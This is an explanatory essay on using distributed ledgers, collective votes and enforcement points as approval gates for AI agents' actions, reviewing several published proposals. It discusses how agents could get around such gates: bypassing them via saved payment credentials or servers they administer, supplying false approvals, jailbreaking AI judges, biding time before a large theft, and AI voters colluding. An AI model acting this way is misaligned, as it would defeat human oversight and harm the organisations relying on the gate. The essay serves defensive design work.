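# Distributed ledgers and collective votes as approval gates for AI actions

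## Ledgers, votes and gates: the basic ideas

An approval gate stops an action from taking effect until somebody gives the required approval. Companies have long used gates for their staff, for example by requiring two signatures on a large payment. Several proposals now apply the idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, for example to send money or change files. In these proposals, the approval comes from a distributed ledger (a record that many computers keep in identical copies), a panel of approvers, or a vote among people. For instance, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes an independent check before any irreversible action by an agent, with escalation to a voting body named the "Judicial DAO".

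### One payment through a gate

Suppose an agent runs an organisation's purchasing and its servers. It makes 2,000 tool calls a day. A tool call is one request to a piece of software, such as reading a file, restarting a server or placing an order. Nearly all the calls are routine, but one is a $250,000 payment to a supplier the organisation has never used. The organisation requires payments of that size to pass an approval gate.

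Suppose the gate has five validators. A validator is any party, human or machine, whose approval counts towards opening the gate. Here they are the finance director, the organisation's bank, an outside auditor, an insurer and a fraud-screening program. The payment goes ahead once three of the five approve, a rule known as k-of-n approval (here, k = 3 and n = 5). The payment passes through five steps: proposal, description, votes, recorded decision and execution.

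The proposal is a structured request that names the paying account, the receiving account, the amount and the invoice. Software computes a hash of it, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, explain that changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different hash, and that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The common SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash, which is enough to identify this payment alone.

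The validators judge the payment from a description on a screen, which includes a summary, an invoice and perhaps an extract from a company register. If the agent wrote the summary and got it wrong, all five may approve for the same bad reason. This is a common-cause error, a mistake that many validators make together because they share a source, a method or a false description. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), a design for human approval of AI workflows, stores the evidence that the reviewer saw alongside the decision, and ties the approval to the hash of the approved item and to the version of the policy in force. If somebody swaps the supplier's account number after the vote, the hashes no longer match and the approval is void, but this check does not catch a summary that was false from the start.

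Each validator votes by adding a digital signature, made with a private key that it keeps secret. It publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact message. The signature identifies a key, not a person. Yaga and colleagues stress that one user can hold many keys, and that nothing in a typical blockchain connects a key to a real-world identity. Two of the five keys might be on the same laptop, and a thief who copies a key can vote with it.

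The votes then go to the ledger, where a smart contract counts them. A smart contract is a program stored on a ledger that runs automatically when its conditions are met. Here, it marks the payment as approved once three of the five keys have signed the hash. Some gates instead hold the payment for a fixed delay, called the veto window, and release it unless somebody objects in time.

The execution step moves the money. It needs an enforcement point, the component that holds the power to act (here, the bank credential) and releases it only on a valid approval. If the agent holds the credential, it can pay the supplier without approval, and the other four steps can't stop it. Most of the work of building a sound enforcement point has to be done outside the ledger.

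A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, combines voting and execution. Its members vote through smart contracts, usually in proportion to the tokens they hold. *What is a DAO?*, an introduction on the Ethereum blockchain's website, describes an arrangement in which a smart contract also holds the organisation's treasury and makes payments automatically when a vote passes. In Nouns, one of the DAOs it lists, a transaction runs if the vote reaches a quorum (the minimum number of votes needed for a decision to count), a majority is in favour and the founders do not veto it. Other DAOs keep the money in a wallet controlled by 5 to 20 trusted members, who carry out what the vote decided.

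If the $250,000 were cryptocurrency in such a treasury, no separate enforcement point would be needed. But dollars in a bank account are not on a ledger, and neither are the organisation's servers, so for most of what this agent does, a DAO could make the decision but not enforce it. Tokens are also often for sale, which makes capture possible, where a party whose interests differ from those the gate is meant to protect gains control of its decisions.

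### What consensus settles

Computers that keep copies of the same record need a consensus protocol, a procedure for agreeing on each new entry, to keep those copies identical. The protocol has to work even when some of the computers fail or send false messages. A blockchain, the best-known kind of distributed ledger, groups entries into blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so altering an old block breaks every later link.

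On an open network such as Bitcoin, anybody may try to add a block, and the protocol makes the attempt expensive. "Proof of work" requires a computer to solve a puzzle by brute force first. With "proof of stake", a computer's chance of adding the next block depends on how much cryptocurrency its owner has locked up. A fixed set of known organisations runs a permissioned ledger, which can do without these costs and is usually faster.

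The classical limit for a group of known computers is that fewer than a third may be faulty or dishonest (n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the number of computers and f the number of bad ones). *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording agents' actions, also cites this limit. Four organisations can therefore tolerate one dishonest member. The protocol accepts an entry only when three of the four confirm it. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of which is honest. An honest computer never confirms two conflicting entries, so the protocol cannot accept both.

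The result is agreement on which valid entries exist and in what order. The order can decide whether a payment is approved. Suppose the auditor approves the payment, then sends a withdrawal at almost the same moment as another validator sends the third approval. If the withdrawal comes first, the count never reaches three. Every copy of the ledger therefore has to record the same order. On some networks the record can still change for a while, because a longer competing chain may replace the newest blocks, so users wait for several more blocks before they rely on a transaction. An entry reaches finality when it can no longer practically be reversed.

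"Valid" here means only that the entry has the right form, the right keys signed it and the contract's conditions hold. The agreement among computers is easy to confuse with the agreement among validators, since people describe both as votes. A hundred computers can all agree that three validators approved a payment, even if approving it was unwise.

The DAO, an early DAO, showed that a transaction can be valid under the code without being what anyone intended. It raised approximately $150 million in 2016, according to IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*. An attacker then used a flaw in its smart contract to withdraw about $50 million, and the network processed the withdrawals because the code allowed them. Yaga and colleagues recount that holders of the currency voted to move to a new version of the blockchain that returned the money, while a minority kept using the old version.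 The word "immutable" therefore needs care, because although a ledger makes tampering visible and difficult, enough of the people who run it can still agree to change it.

The difference between a valid action and a wise one is at least as large for AI agents. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a survey broadly favourable to the technology, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that a blockchain cannot determine whether a model's reasoning is correct or a tool call is safe. They think it is useful for keeping shared records of identities, permissions and commitments among parties who distrust one another.

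### The oracle problem

Whether to pay the new supplier depends on facts about the outside world, such as whether the company exists and whether the account belongs to it. A smart contract cannot look these up, because each computer on the ledger runs the contract for itself and all of them must get the same result, whereas a website might give different answers a second apart. A person, sensor or service, called an "oracle", has to bring the data in from outside.

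Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, explains that a blockchain can guarantee the integrity of data once it is recorded, but not that the data was true when it was entered. This is the oracle problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that blockchain-based financial services lost over $400 million in 2022 alone, across 41 attacks that manipulated oracles.

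Most of the remedies that Caldarelli reviews still require trust in something else. A service named Oraclize attached cryptographic proof that data had arrived unaltered from its source, but the source could still be wrong. Another service, Orisi, asked many reporters instead of one. Reporters can collude, and one person can pose as many (a Sybil attack). AI can filter out suspicious inputs and compare sources, but it depends on inputs that it cannot verify.

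The problem can still be manageable in a given case. Caldarelli gives the example of a university certificate. A digital signature shows that the university issued it, which is enough for most purposes, although it does not prove that the contents are true. The bank could similarly sign a statement that the receiving account belongs to the named supplier, and anyone who trusts the bank could accept that. AI agents pose a harder problem because the agent is often the oracle. It found the supplier, read the invoice and wrote the summary, and the ledger will preserve that summary whether or not it is accurate.

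### A shared ledger or an ordinary database

One company could run the whole gate on an ordinary approval database. Hashes, signatures and a three-of-five rule all work there, and the system would be faster and simpler. But the validators would lose protection against whoever controls the database. An administrator or an intruder could delete a rejection, or change the rule from three approvals to one. *When Can a Distributed Ledger Replace a Trusted Third Party?* (2018) points out the risk of intruders for any single record-keeper. In the purchasing example, the intruder might be the agent, since it runs the organisation's servers and the database may well be on one of them.

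Wüst and Gervais, in *Do You Need A Blockchain?*, compared ledgers with centrally managed databases. *A Primer for Blockchain* (2019) quotes their conclusion that a ledger only makes sense when several parties who distrust each other want to change a common record and will not agree on a third party to run it. *SoK* (2019), a review of uses for blockchains, considers whether a system needs shared governance or shared operation. If it needs neither, the consensus protocol is probably needless overhead.

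By these tests, an organisation that guards only its own money and trusts its own finance department should use a database, preferably on machines that the agent cannot reach. A ledger is worth considering when the bank, the insurer and the auditor each need assurance that none of the others can rewrite the votes or change the rule. Control of the ledger must then be shared in practice. Yaga and colleagues warn that the owner or consortium behind a permissioned ledger can replace any number of blocks. If the agent's developer owns all the computers that run the ledger, the ledger protects outsiders about as well as the developer's database would.

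Sceptics go further. In *Do you need a Blockchain?*, Gerard (2018) thinks tamper-proof, append-only records deserve wider use but calls the "distributed" part largely superfluous, because real projects almost always have a trusted administrator. A transparency log is a middle option. One operator runs it, and anyone can check that the operator has not secretly rewritten it. Web browsers already depend on such logs to police the certificates that identify websites.

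*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compared several such arrangements for keeping records of agents. It found that a public blockchain is justified only where the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. Cost is a weak objection to the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. Storing one fingerprint for every 100 events on them was projected to cost $2.30 per 100,000 events (50 days of work for the purchasing agent), compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

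To run a gate, the validators need more than a trustworthy record. A transparency log would let the auditor prove next week that somebody tampered with the votes, but the $250,000 may be gone by then. A shared ledger can also let the validators apply the three-of-five rule jointly, so that no one party decides whether the payment has passed.

### Recording, checking and voting

Writing about blockchains and AI often runs together three different jobs: recording actions, checking them against rules, and voting on them.

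The flight recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues logs actions but does not block them, so it would record the $250,000 leaving the account without stopping the transfer. It logs each action from the agent's proposal to the effect, including any human approval. In tests on mostly synthetic data, it exposed every edit, deletion and reordering that the researchers tried. The log is not guaranteed to be complete, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry.

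A log entry is also weaker than an approval, even when the entry reads "approved". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a person to authorise each external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's own log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. Zhao counts this as a breach of the policy, and adds that even complete records do not show what the approver understood.

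Checking a proposed action against rules can stop it. *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines* (Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which a smart contract checks whether the agent is on an approved list and whether the action stays within safety limits. If both hold, the contract records the action and another component carries it out. On simulated traffic, health and inventory tasks, the contract blocked 14 unsafe actions that a version without any checks performed, and the average decision took 1.82 seconds instead of 1.42. Because the comparison was with no checks at all, the improvement can be attributed to the rules, and the same rules on a single server would presumably have blocked the same 14 actions.

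Nobody in that prototype considers whether an action is a good idea. If the limit for a purchase were $300,000, the payment to the new supplier would pass. Voters can consider facts that the rules don't cover, such as the finance director knowing that the warehouse is already full. But voting takes people's time, and no panel could properly consider 2,000 calls a day. A workable gate for this agent would probably record every call, check most of them by rule and put only a handful to a vote.

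## The proposals and the oversight role they give the gate

If only a few of an agent's actions go to a vote, someone must decide who votes, what they vote on and what happens when they refuse. The proposals differ on all three points.

### A signature for agents in good standing

Melanie Swan, a philosopher who writes about blockchains, made the oldest of these proposals in November 2014. Whatever goal an AI pursues, it will probably need to prove its identity, obtain data and computing power, and pay for things. She suggested that a network could require its consensus mechanism to sign each of these transactions before executing it, and that only agents with a good reputation would get a signature. In *We Should Consider The Future World As One Of Multi-Species Intelligence*, Swan (2015) described this as a system of checks and balances, though "perhaps not a full answer" to the problem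 of enforcing friendly AI.

This gate checks the agent's reputation without assessing the merits of the action. In the purchasing example, the gate would approve the $250,000 payment to any supplier if the agent had a good record. Someone also has to decide what raises or lowers an agent's reputation, which brings back the oracle problem.

*Blockchain Thinking* (2017), a longer and openly speculative article by Swan in Technology and Society, adds two other reasons for optimism. The first is that a blockchain is a permanent public record, so anyone can inspect what an AI is doing. The second is that nobody can modify a smart contract once it is running, so the AI cannot change its behaviour. Both points hold only for what the AI does through the contract. If the AI is a neural network on a private server, the ledger might show a $250,000 payment to a supplier but not the reason for it, and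 the owner can retrain the network at any time.

The same article makes the bolder claim that it does not matter if malicious agents pose as good ones. It argues that the reputation requirement and the network's incentives would lead all of them to behave well, much as sociopaths often lead productive lives in human society. If that were true, nobody would have to work out what an AI really wants.

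Reputation deters a purely self-interested agent from betrayal only while D < p × R, where D is the gain from one betrayal, R is the future income that good standing brings, and p is the chance that the network detects the betrayal and excludes the agent. If good standing is worth $4,000 a month for the next five years, R is $240,000, ignoring interest. The agent then gains by diverting a single $250,000 payment, even if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is one half, the agent gains from any theft above $120,000.

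A patient malicious agent would therefore behave perfectly until a large enough opportunity came along, and its spotless record would help it get one. Exclusion is also a weak threat to an agent that can return under a new identity, or that needs the network for only one act. Human societies restrain sociopaths with police, courts and limits on what any one person can do, as well as with reputation.

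The network could cap the size of transactions, so that D stays small, or demand a deposit that a cheating agent forfeits. Both are reasonable fixes for theft, but they do much less to prevent harm with no obvious price, such as deleting a hospital's only copy of its patient records.

### Contracts between generations of AI

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) sets out a far more elaborate scheme. Carlson, a researcher in a hospital neurosurgery department, went through published lists of the ways artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that exceeds human abilities) could become dangerous, and looked for safety measures against each. Carlson calls the eleven resulting measures "axioms" and proposes them as necessary and sufficient, but offers no formal proof and accepts that one may be impossible.

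Four of the axioms put information on a ledger: the AI's ethical rules, a definition of morality, the verified identities of people and machines, and an audit trail of the components in use. A fifth places the ethical rules at the root of whatever system controls the AI's behaviour. Two more give every critical piece of hardware and software an ID code and the ability to detect faults and shut down. The remaining four act as a gate: developers would need a licence to use advanced AI technology, smart contracts would enforce the terms, the key programs would run on a decentralised network, and society could deny resources to an AI that misbehaved.

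In Carlson's proposal, the first voters would be people. A smart contract could release critical algorithms only with the consent of two-thirds, or all, of the signatories to a document such as the Asilomar AI Principles. At the time, 1,273 AI workers had signed these guidelines, so a two-thirds vote would have required 849 of them. If consent had to be unanimous, one signatory could block a release by objecting or by losing a key.

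Denial of resources would work through petitions on the ledger. A contract could start a petition automatically when someone detected behaviour that broke the principles, and the AI would lose access to the specified technology. Carlson also imagines a token for buying server time. It would check whether the buyer complied with safety agreements before the purchase went through.

Carlson expects AI to outpace human monitoring, so human voting would not last. Once an AI can improve its own programming, new generations might succeed each other in fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to review. People would therefore have to write the conditions in advance and leave smart contracts to enforce them. A new generation could not run without components licensed from the previous one. Each component would stay inactive until every party to the contract had cleared it, just as a dividing cell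 halts at a checkpoint until it passes certain tests. Because nothing runs without clearance, a check that breaks down stops the process, whereas a veto window lets an action proceed unless someone objects.

The strength of this argument depends on how fast the dangerous step would be. A human vote is useless if the step takes a fraction of a second. But training a new model today takes weeks or months, which leaves people plenty of time to vote on whether to begin, and the $250,000 payment could wait a few hours for a vote.

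In the later stages, the voters would be AIs. Carlson's example is a generation of 500 AGIs that must reach consensus on the ledger to unlock the technology for the next generation. The inspiration is the mathematician John von Neumann's work on building a reliable machine from many unreliable parts that check each other. Under the classical limit for consensus protocols, a group of 500 voters could tolerate 166 bad ones.

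But redundancy helps only if the parts tend to fail separately. Five hundred copies of one model would share its flaws, and a flaw that led one copy to approve a dangerous successor would probably lead all of them to approve it. Using different models may not solve this problem. In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out that distinct AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others.

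Carlson expects self-interest to lead the 500 to pass on the best available values and controls, but a group of AIs with a shared interest could just as well agree to pass on something else. The scheme also assumes that no single AI pulls far ahead before the voting starts. Carlson grants that the eleven axioms alone do not seem to solve the case where one does.

The scheme defines morality as the absence of force and fraud, so every voluntary exchange counts as moral. Carlson admits that this definition does not stop an extremely persuasive AI from gaining control of more and more resources with their owners' free agreement. This admission matters more for approval gates than the previous one because the same AI could persuade 849 signatories to release an algorithm. Their signatures would be genuine, so the contract would release it as designed.

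Elsewhere, Carlson lists ethical rules stored on a ledger as a defence against deception and persuasion. The ledger would prevent anyone from altering the rules, but making an AI follow them would take a reliable way to build them into its behaviour, and Carlson leaves the details to future work. Carlson is also too confident in the ledgers, repeatedly describing them as unhackable less than three years after the attack on The DAO.

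### Approving agents instead of actions

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) gives people a more lasting role. Its framework, ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), would enter AI agents in a global registry and sort them into four tiers of risk. The tier depends on how independently an agent acts, how complex its decisions are, how much it adapts and how much harm or good it could do. ETHOS would ban agents with an unacceptable risk, such as those built for mass surveillance. High-risk agents, such as those that diagnose patients or manage money, would need audits and continuous monitoring. Moderate-risk agents, such as customer service agents, would have to meet rules on disclosure, privacy and bias. Developers of minimal-risk agents could certify their own products.

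A DAO would govern the system. Its members would include developers, regulators, auditors, ethicists and ordinary users, and they would vote on ethical guidelines, risk thresholds and whether to approve high-risk agents. Some votes would count more than others. A doctor's vote might have more weight in a decision about a medical agent, and members could earn weight by participating reliably over time.

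An agent that meets the standards receives "soulbound tokens", which are certificates on the ledger that the holder cannot transfer. If it later breaches the standards, a smart contract flags or revokes the token, and the agent may not be deployed further until its developer fixes the problem.

The purchasing agent handles large sums, so it would presumably count as high-risk, and the DAO would vote on it once. After that, the agent could make its 2,000 tool calls a day, including the $250,000 payment, without another vote. This avoids the workload problem, but voters have to judge in advance how an agent will behave in situations none of them has seen. Ruan's "Judicial DAO", by contrast, can consider individual irreversible actions.

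Between votes, machines would run most of ETHOS. Oracles would report on each agent's performance, validators who had deposited tokens would approve the reports by majority, and smart contracts would move agents between tiers. A validator who approved false data would lose its deposit. This penalty probably works better against a single dishonest validator than against an error that many validators share. One of the main ways to catch a false report is to compare validators with each other, and that may not reveal the error if they all used the same bad source.

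A smart contract can carry out only some of the sanctions by itself. It can revoke a token, because the token exists on the ledger. Stopping an agent that runs on its owner's server requires the cooperation of the owner, the hosting company or the businesses that deal with the agent. If a bank refused instructions from uncertified agents, for example, revoking an agent's token would prevent it from using that bank.

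Chaffer and colleagues describe ETHOS as conceptual and have not tested it. They admit that some of its many parts may prove incompatible, and they expect difficulty reaching global agreement on ethical standards. They suggest a pilot in an industry such as finance.

### Holding back payment until the work passes

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give smart contracts a much narrower role. They consider the possibility that general intelligence will first emerge from many specialised agents that hire one another, with no single system able to do everything. They want such agents to trade in a controlled market with four layers of protection: the market's own rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Smart contracts are one of ten measures in the first layer.

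Suppose the purchasing agent hires a research agent to investigate the new supplier. The contract sets the fee and constraints, such as a limit on computing power and a list of databases that the research agent may not open. An ordinary smart contract cannot assess the quality of a written report, so a separate AI system, the "AI judge", receives the research agent's report and the constraints and returns a pass or a fail. The contract releases the fee after a pass. After a fail, it withholds the fee and alerts whoever is responsible for oversight.

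The judge is an oracle and has the same weaknesses as other oracles. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could manipulate the judge or "jailbreak" it (trick it into ignoring its instructions), and they want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly.

A refusal in this design comes after the work is done. If the research agent has already copied the supplier's confidential files, withholding its fee will not undo the copying. The contract only provides an incentive, so the same arithmetic applies as in Swan's reputation system. Tomašev and colleagues strengthen the incentive with a deposit, which an agent must pay before it takes on a high-consequence task and loses if an independent AI overseer finds it malicious or negligent. With a deposit B, the condition for good behaviour becomes D < p × (R + B). For the agent with $240,000 of future income and a one-half chance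 of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $260,000 to protect a payment of $250,000. That is a lot of money to lock up, but better detection would reduce it. If detection were certain, a deposit of just over $10,000 would be enough.

For actions that reach the outside world, such as financial transactions, they propose a more familiar gate, in which a person verifies the output first. They doubt this is enough, because a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or produce more requests than anyone could check properly. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence on how often either problem would occur.

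### People or machines

The table sets the proposals side by side. Carlson appears twice because the voters change as AI advances.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swan | The network's consensus mechanism | The agent's reputation | The agent's transactions do not run |
| Carlson, early stage | People who have signed a set of principles | Access to critical algorithms | No licence |
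| Carlson, later stage | Several AIs, perhaps 500 | The technology for the next generation | The technology stays locked |
| Chaffer and colleagues | A DAO of experts, officials and users | High-risk agents | No approval for the agent |
| Tomašev and colleagues | An AI judge | A completed task | No payment, and an alert to overseers |

These proposals give people the rare decisions and leave the frequent or fast ones to machines. That division is sensible up to a point, and people also have a better claim to decide which risks a society should accept. But a rare human decision may determine very little if machines handle everything that follows from it.

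In Carlson's scheme, the human role shrinks in stages. At first people license AI technology to each other, then AIs license it from people, and finally AIs license it from other AIs. ETHOS combines broad participation with automation meant to minimise human intervention, and it is hard to have much of both.

In the prototype by Jan and colleagues, a contract applies fixed rules without a vote. Some researchers use panels of AI models that can outvote a faulty member. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, would require large computing hardware to receive regular signatures from outside institutions to keep running.

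### Four jobs for one gate

The proposals expect the gate to do up to four things, and a ledger contributes very different amounts to each.

The most obvious oversight role for the gate is a veto. Swan's unsigned transaction, Carlson's locked component and an unapproved agent under ETHOS are all cases where a refusal is meant to prevent something. Whether it does depends on the enforcement point, and the ledger is often optional. Allen and colleagues note that none of the voting mechanisms DAOs have developed strictly requires a blockchain.

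Separation of powers is meant to stop any one party from authorising a dangerous step alone. Carlson compares it to making sure nobody holds all the nuclear launch codes. A shared ledger helps if its members are independent in practice, but it can divide power only to a limited extent. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their market needs some central infrastructure for enforcement, and they warn that powerful people, or the AI system itself, could capture that infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

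A third job is to keep evidence that nobody can secretly alter. Carlson wants an audit trail to identify which component failed, Chaffer and colleagues want one to settle disputes, and Tomašev and colleagues want to trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it. Ledgers do this job best, but they would preserve an agent's false account of its own reasoning just as well as a true one.

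The last is a commitment that the operator cannot quietly drop. A company might promise in January that no payment above $100,000 will leave without three approvals, then remove the rule in March because it is slowing orders. If the rule is in a contract that the bank and the auditor also control, the company needs their agreement to remove it, and the change is recorded. Carlson proposes something similar for the Asilomar principles, which only a consensus of the signatories could amend.

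This may be the most useful of the four for AI developers, whose safety promises are otherwise easy to revise. But Swan observed in 2015 that a contract in code will execute even if conditions have changed, so a bad rule is as hard to drop as a good one. Many DAOs therefore give a small security council the power to overturn votes, which again requires trusting a few people.

Binding a developer to a promise about the AI model itself is also hard. Allen and colleagues describe a scheme in which developers would deposit money and lose it if they failed to prove they had trained a model as a community decided. But the methods for proving how a developer trained a model are far from adequate for the largest models.

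As of August 2026, their survey found that AI companies had explored community control over how models behave but had not put it into practice. In one project that involved Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model, and the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. This is encouraging evidence for asking the public, but the project did not require a ledger, and the vote gave participants no power over what the company released. According to the survey, the leading developers have little commercial reason to give up control unless regulation or competition pushes them to. Because an AI model runs on a company's own servers, somebody at the company would still have to switch it off after a vote against it.

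## How an approval becomes the only way to act

A vote can block an AI's action only if the AI lacks the power to act until the vote passes. How hard this is to arrange depends mostly on where that power is held.

### Assets on a ledger and everything else

If the organisation keeps cryptocurrency in a smart contract that requires three of five signatures, the ledger's rules prevent an agent with only two from moving the money. Every computer that follows those rules will reject the transfer, however many times the agent submits it. Controlling the organisation's servers would not help the agent either, unless the validators' keys are on them. The ledger is also the record of who owns the money, so there is no other way to move it.

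Most of an agent's actions take effect in systems outside the ledger, which don't check it before acting. A mail server sends email for anyone with a valid login, a deployment system releases code to customers for anyone with a valid key, and a cloud provider shuts down a server for anyone with the right credentials. A factory machine follows its controller. Zhu and colleagues count authorisation rules and payment conditions among the things a smart contract can encode, but a contract rule about sending email can't stop a mail server that doesn't check the ledger. They treat the link between such rules and agents that run outside the ledger as an open research question.

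To enforce a vote on these actions, the organisation has to take the credentials away from the agent and give them to an enforcement point. The agent can then only submit requests. *Who Authorizes the Request*, a demonstration at a meeting of the internet standards body IETF, uses two components. One checks where a request came from, whether policy allows it and whether the user consented, then signs its verdict. The other verifies the signature before executing the request. Editing the verdict invalidates the signature, and each verdict can be used only once.

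The bank would be the best enforcement point for the $250,000 payment. If it required three signatures for any transfer above $100,000, stealing the organisation's login would not let the agent make the payment. If the bank offers no such service, the organisation has to build its own enforcement point, probably a separate machine that holds the bank credential, checks the signatures and sends the payment. Some proposals use the computing hardware as the enforcement point.

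### Anderson's three conditions

The US Air Force had a similar problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and it worried about a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. An AI agent is in much the same position, since it has legitimate access and can write and run code.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions about this threat. The panel wanted a "reference monitor" between programs and everything they might reach. It would check each attempt to read, change or run something against a list of what the program's user was allowed to do. The monitor had to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to be completely analyzed and tested.

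"Always invoked" means that no route to the money avoids the check. The bank's payment interface is one route, but the organisation probably has others, such as a company card saved in a browser, the payroll system, or a banking session left open on the finance director's laptop. An agent that runs the servers might reach several of them. Anderson's rule for exceptions is that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions. If the payroll software can pay anybody without approval, it is part of the gate, and so is everyone who can add a name to the payroll.

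The enforcement point must be tamper-proof, so it cannot run on a server that the agent administers. The agent could replace the program, swap the list of five keys, or restore an old backup from a time when one approval was enough. The agent must also not control anything the enforcement point relies on. If the enforcement point asks a server that the agent controls for the result of the vote, the agent can supply a false "approved", so the enforcement point should verify the three signatures itself. If approvals expire, it also needs a clock that the agent cannot change.

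The mechanism must be small because somebody has to be able to verify that it works correctly in every case. A program that checks three signatures, compares a hash, looks at an expiry time and sends one instruction to the bank might take a few hundred lines, and a careful engineer could check all of it. Nobody could do that if the enforcement point used a language model to decide whether the validators had meant to approve. The validators' judgement can be as complex as necessary, so long as the part that holds the bank credential stays simple.

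Anderson's example of a system that failed all three conditions is Honeywell's GCOS III operating system. It confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of its supervisor program ran without that check, including when working on a user's behalf. Even if the supervisor is counted as the security mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

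Anderson did not think such attack exercises could prove a system safe. If a team failed to get in, the system's security would still be unknown. The same is true of an approval gate that survives a week of attacks by a test agent. The panel also saw little chance of making a system secure by adding protection afterwards. Most organisations would be doing this, because they would be fitting a gate to accounts, cards and scripts that have accumulated over years.

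The three conditions do not cover everything, because the panel assumed that the system had correctly identified its users and that the hardware worked. Even a perfect enforcement point would accept a signature made with a stolen key.

### The Distributed Trust Framework

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) presents one of the most fully specified designs for turning a panel's approval into the power to act. Ordinary access control is based on who is making a request. He and Yu think this is inadequate for agents, because an agent with valid credentials can send a well-formed command that does serious harm. In their Distributed Trust Framework, the agent has no standing permission to make high-stakes changes, and the system creates a new, narrow permission for each change it approves.

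The framework distributes judgement among several evaluators but, despite its name, does not need a distributed ledger. The prototype keeps its records in a tamper-evident database run by Amazon. He and Yu built the framework for cloud operations such as shutting down a server, but the same steps would work for the payment.

The agent first submits an intent, I. The system puts the request into a standard form, gathers the relevant context, C, and applies the current policy, P. This produces a "Justification Proof", JP = f(I, C, P), which is a structured file rather than a mathematical proof. It records the exact change, the facts at the time, the policy applied, the level of risk, and a boundary, B, on what an approval could authorise. The boundary specifies the action, the resource, the time limit and any conditions to recheck at the last moment. Here it might allow one transfer of $250,000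 to one account within five minutes, provided that nobody has edited the supplier's record. The agent's own account of its reasoning cannot replace any of these fields.

Several evaluators then examine the same file independently. Each signs an attestation to approve, reject or abstain, and can attach objections. Of the prototype's seven evaluators, two check policy, two check the state of the system and what depends on it, one assesses risk, one simulates the effect, and one refers the case to a person.

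A decision rule, q, combines the attestations, A, under settings, Γ, that depend on the risk. It rejects the request if any evaluator with a veto rejects it or if total rejections reach a set limit. Otherwise, it approves the request once at least k evaluators have approved, and escalates it if too few have. This is k-of-n approval with vetoes. In the prototype, a high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three classes of evaluator, which should reduce common-cause error. He and Yu acknowledge that evaluators who share a data source or blind spot give less protection than the same number of independent evaluators.

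After an approval, the Execution Broker issues an "Execution Identity" (EI), a temporary credential that works only inside the boundary. For destructive actions, it typically lasted 300 seconds. The broker enforces the approval by refusing any command that differs from the approved action, resource or time. The system stores everything from the intent to the outcome in an "Evidence Chain" (EC), including for requests it refused.

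He and Yu summarise the design in four invariants, statements that must hold for every request. Below, X is the executed action, D is the decision, O is the outcome, and ∅ means "nothing". He and Yu also attach a time index to each variable, which is omitted here.

- No high-stakes action runs without a valid Justification Proof: if X ≠ ∅, then there is a JP = f(I, C, P).
- No credential exists unless the decision rule approved the request: EI ≠ ∅ ⇒ q(A, Γ) = approve.
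- No credential allows more than the boundary in the proof: if EI ≠ ∅, then Scope(EI) ⪯ B, where ⪯ means "is no broader than".
- Every request has exactly one complete evidence record: for every I, |EC| = 1, and EC includes D, EI, X and O.

As written, the first invariant requires only that a proof exists. The link between that proof and the action that runs depends on the broker's final check and on the assumption that the cloud platform enforces the credential's limits.

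He and Yu make two other assumptions that matter even more. The first is that nobody has compromised the verification layer, which includes the evaluators' software, the broker and the evidence store. The second is that every governed action passes through it. These are Anderson's tamper-proof and always-invoked conditions, so the framework assumes the parts that are probably hardest to achieve. If the purchasing agent found a saved company card, it could spend money outside the framework while all four invariants held for every request the framework processed. The prototype does fairly well on size, with about 4,500 lines of code, including 900 for the broker, although it also relies on Amazon's credential service and many sources of data.

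He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe, for example because they relied on outdated information or targeted protected resources. The framework blocked or escalated all 2,400. Ordinary standing credentials stopped none of them, and a single policy check in front of those credentials stopped 86%. The average decision took 58 milliseconds, excluding any time for people to deliberate.

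The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because He and Yu designed both the unsafe requests and the rules for catching them. They present the result as a check that the mechanism enforces its own rules. Their metrics leave out how often the framework wrongly held up the 7,600 legitimate requests, which matters because a gate that refused every request would also have stopped all 2,400 unsafe ones.

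The tests that removed one part of the system are more informative. When a single evaluator could approve a request, 61 of 200 cases with malformed evaluator output would have gone ahead. When the researchers kept the voting but removed the temporary credential, all 300 attempts to use an approval for a different action, resource or time became possible, because the agent had broad permissions of its own and did not need the evaluators' approval.

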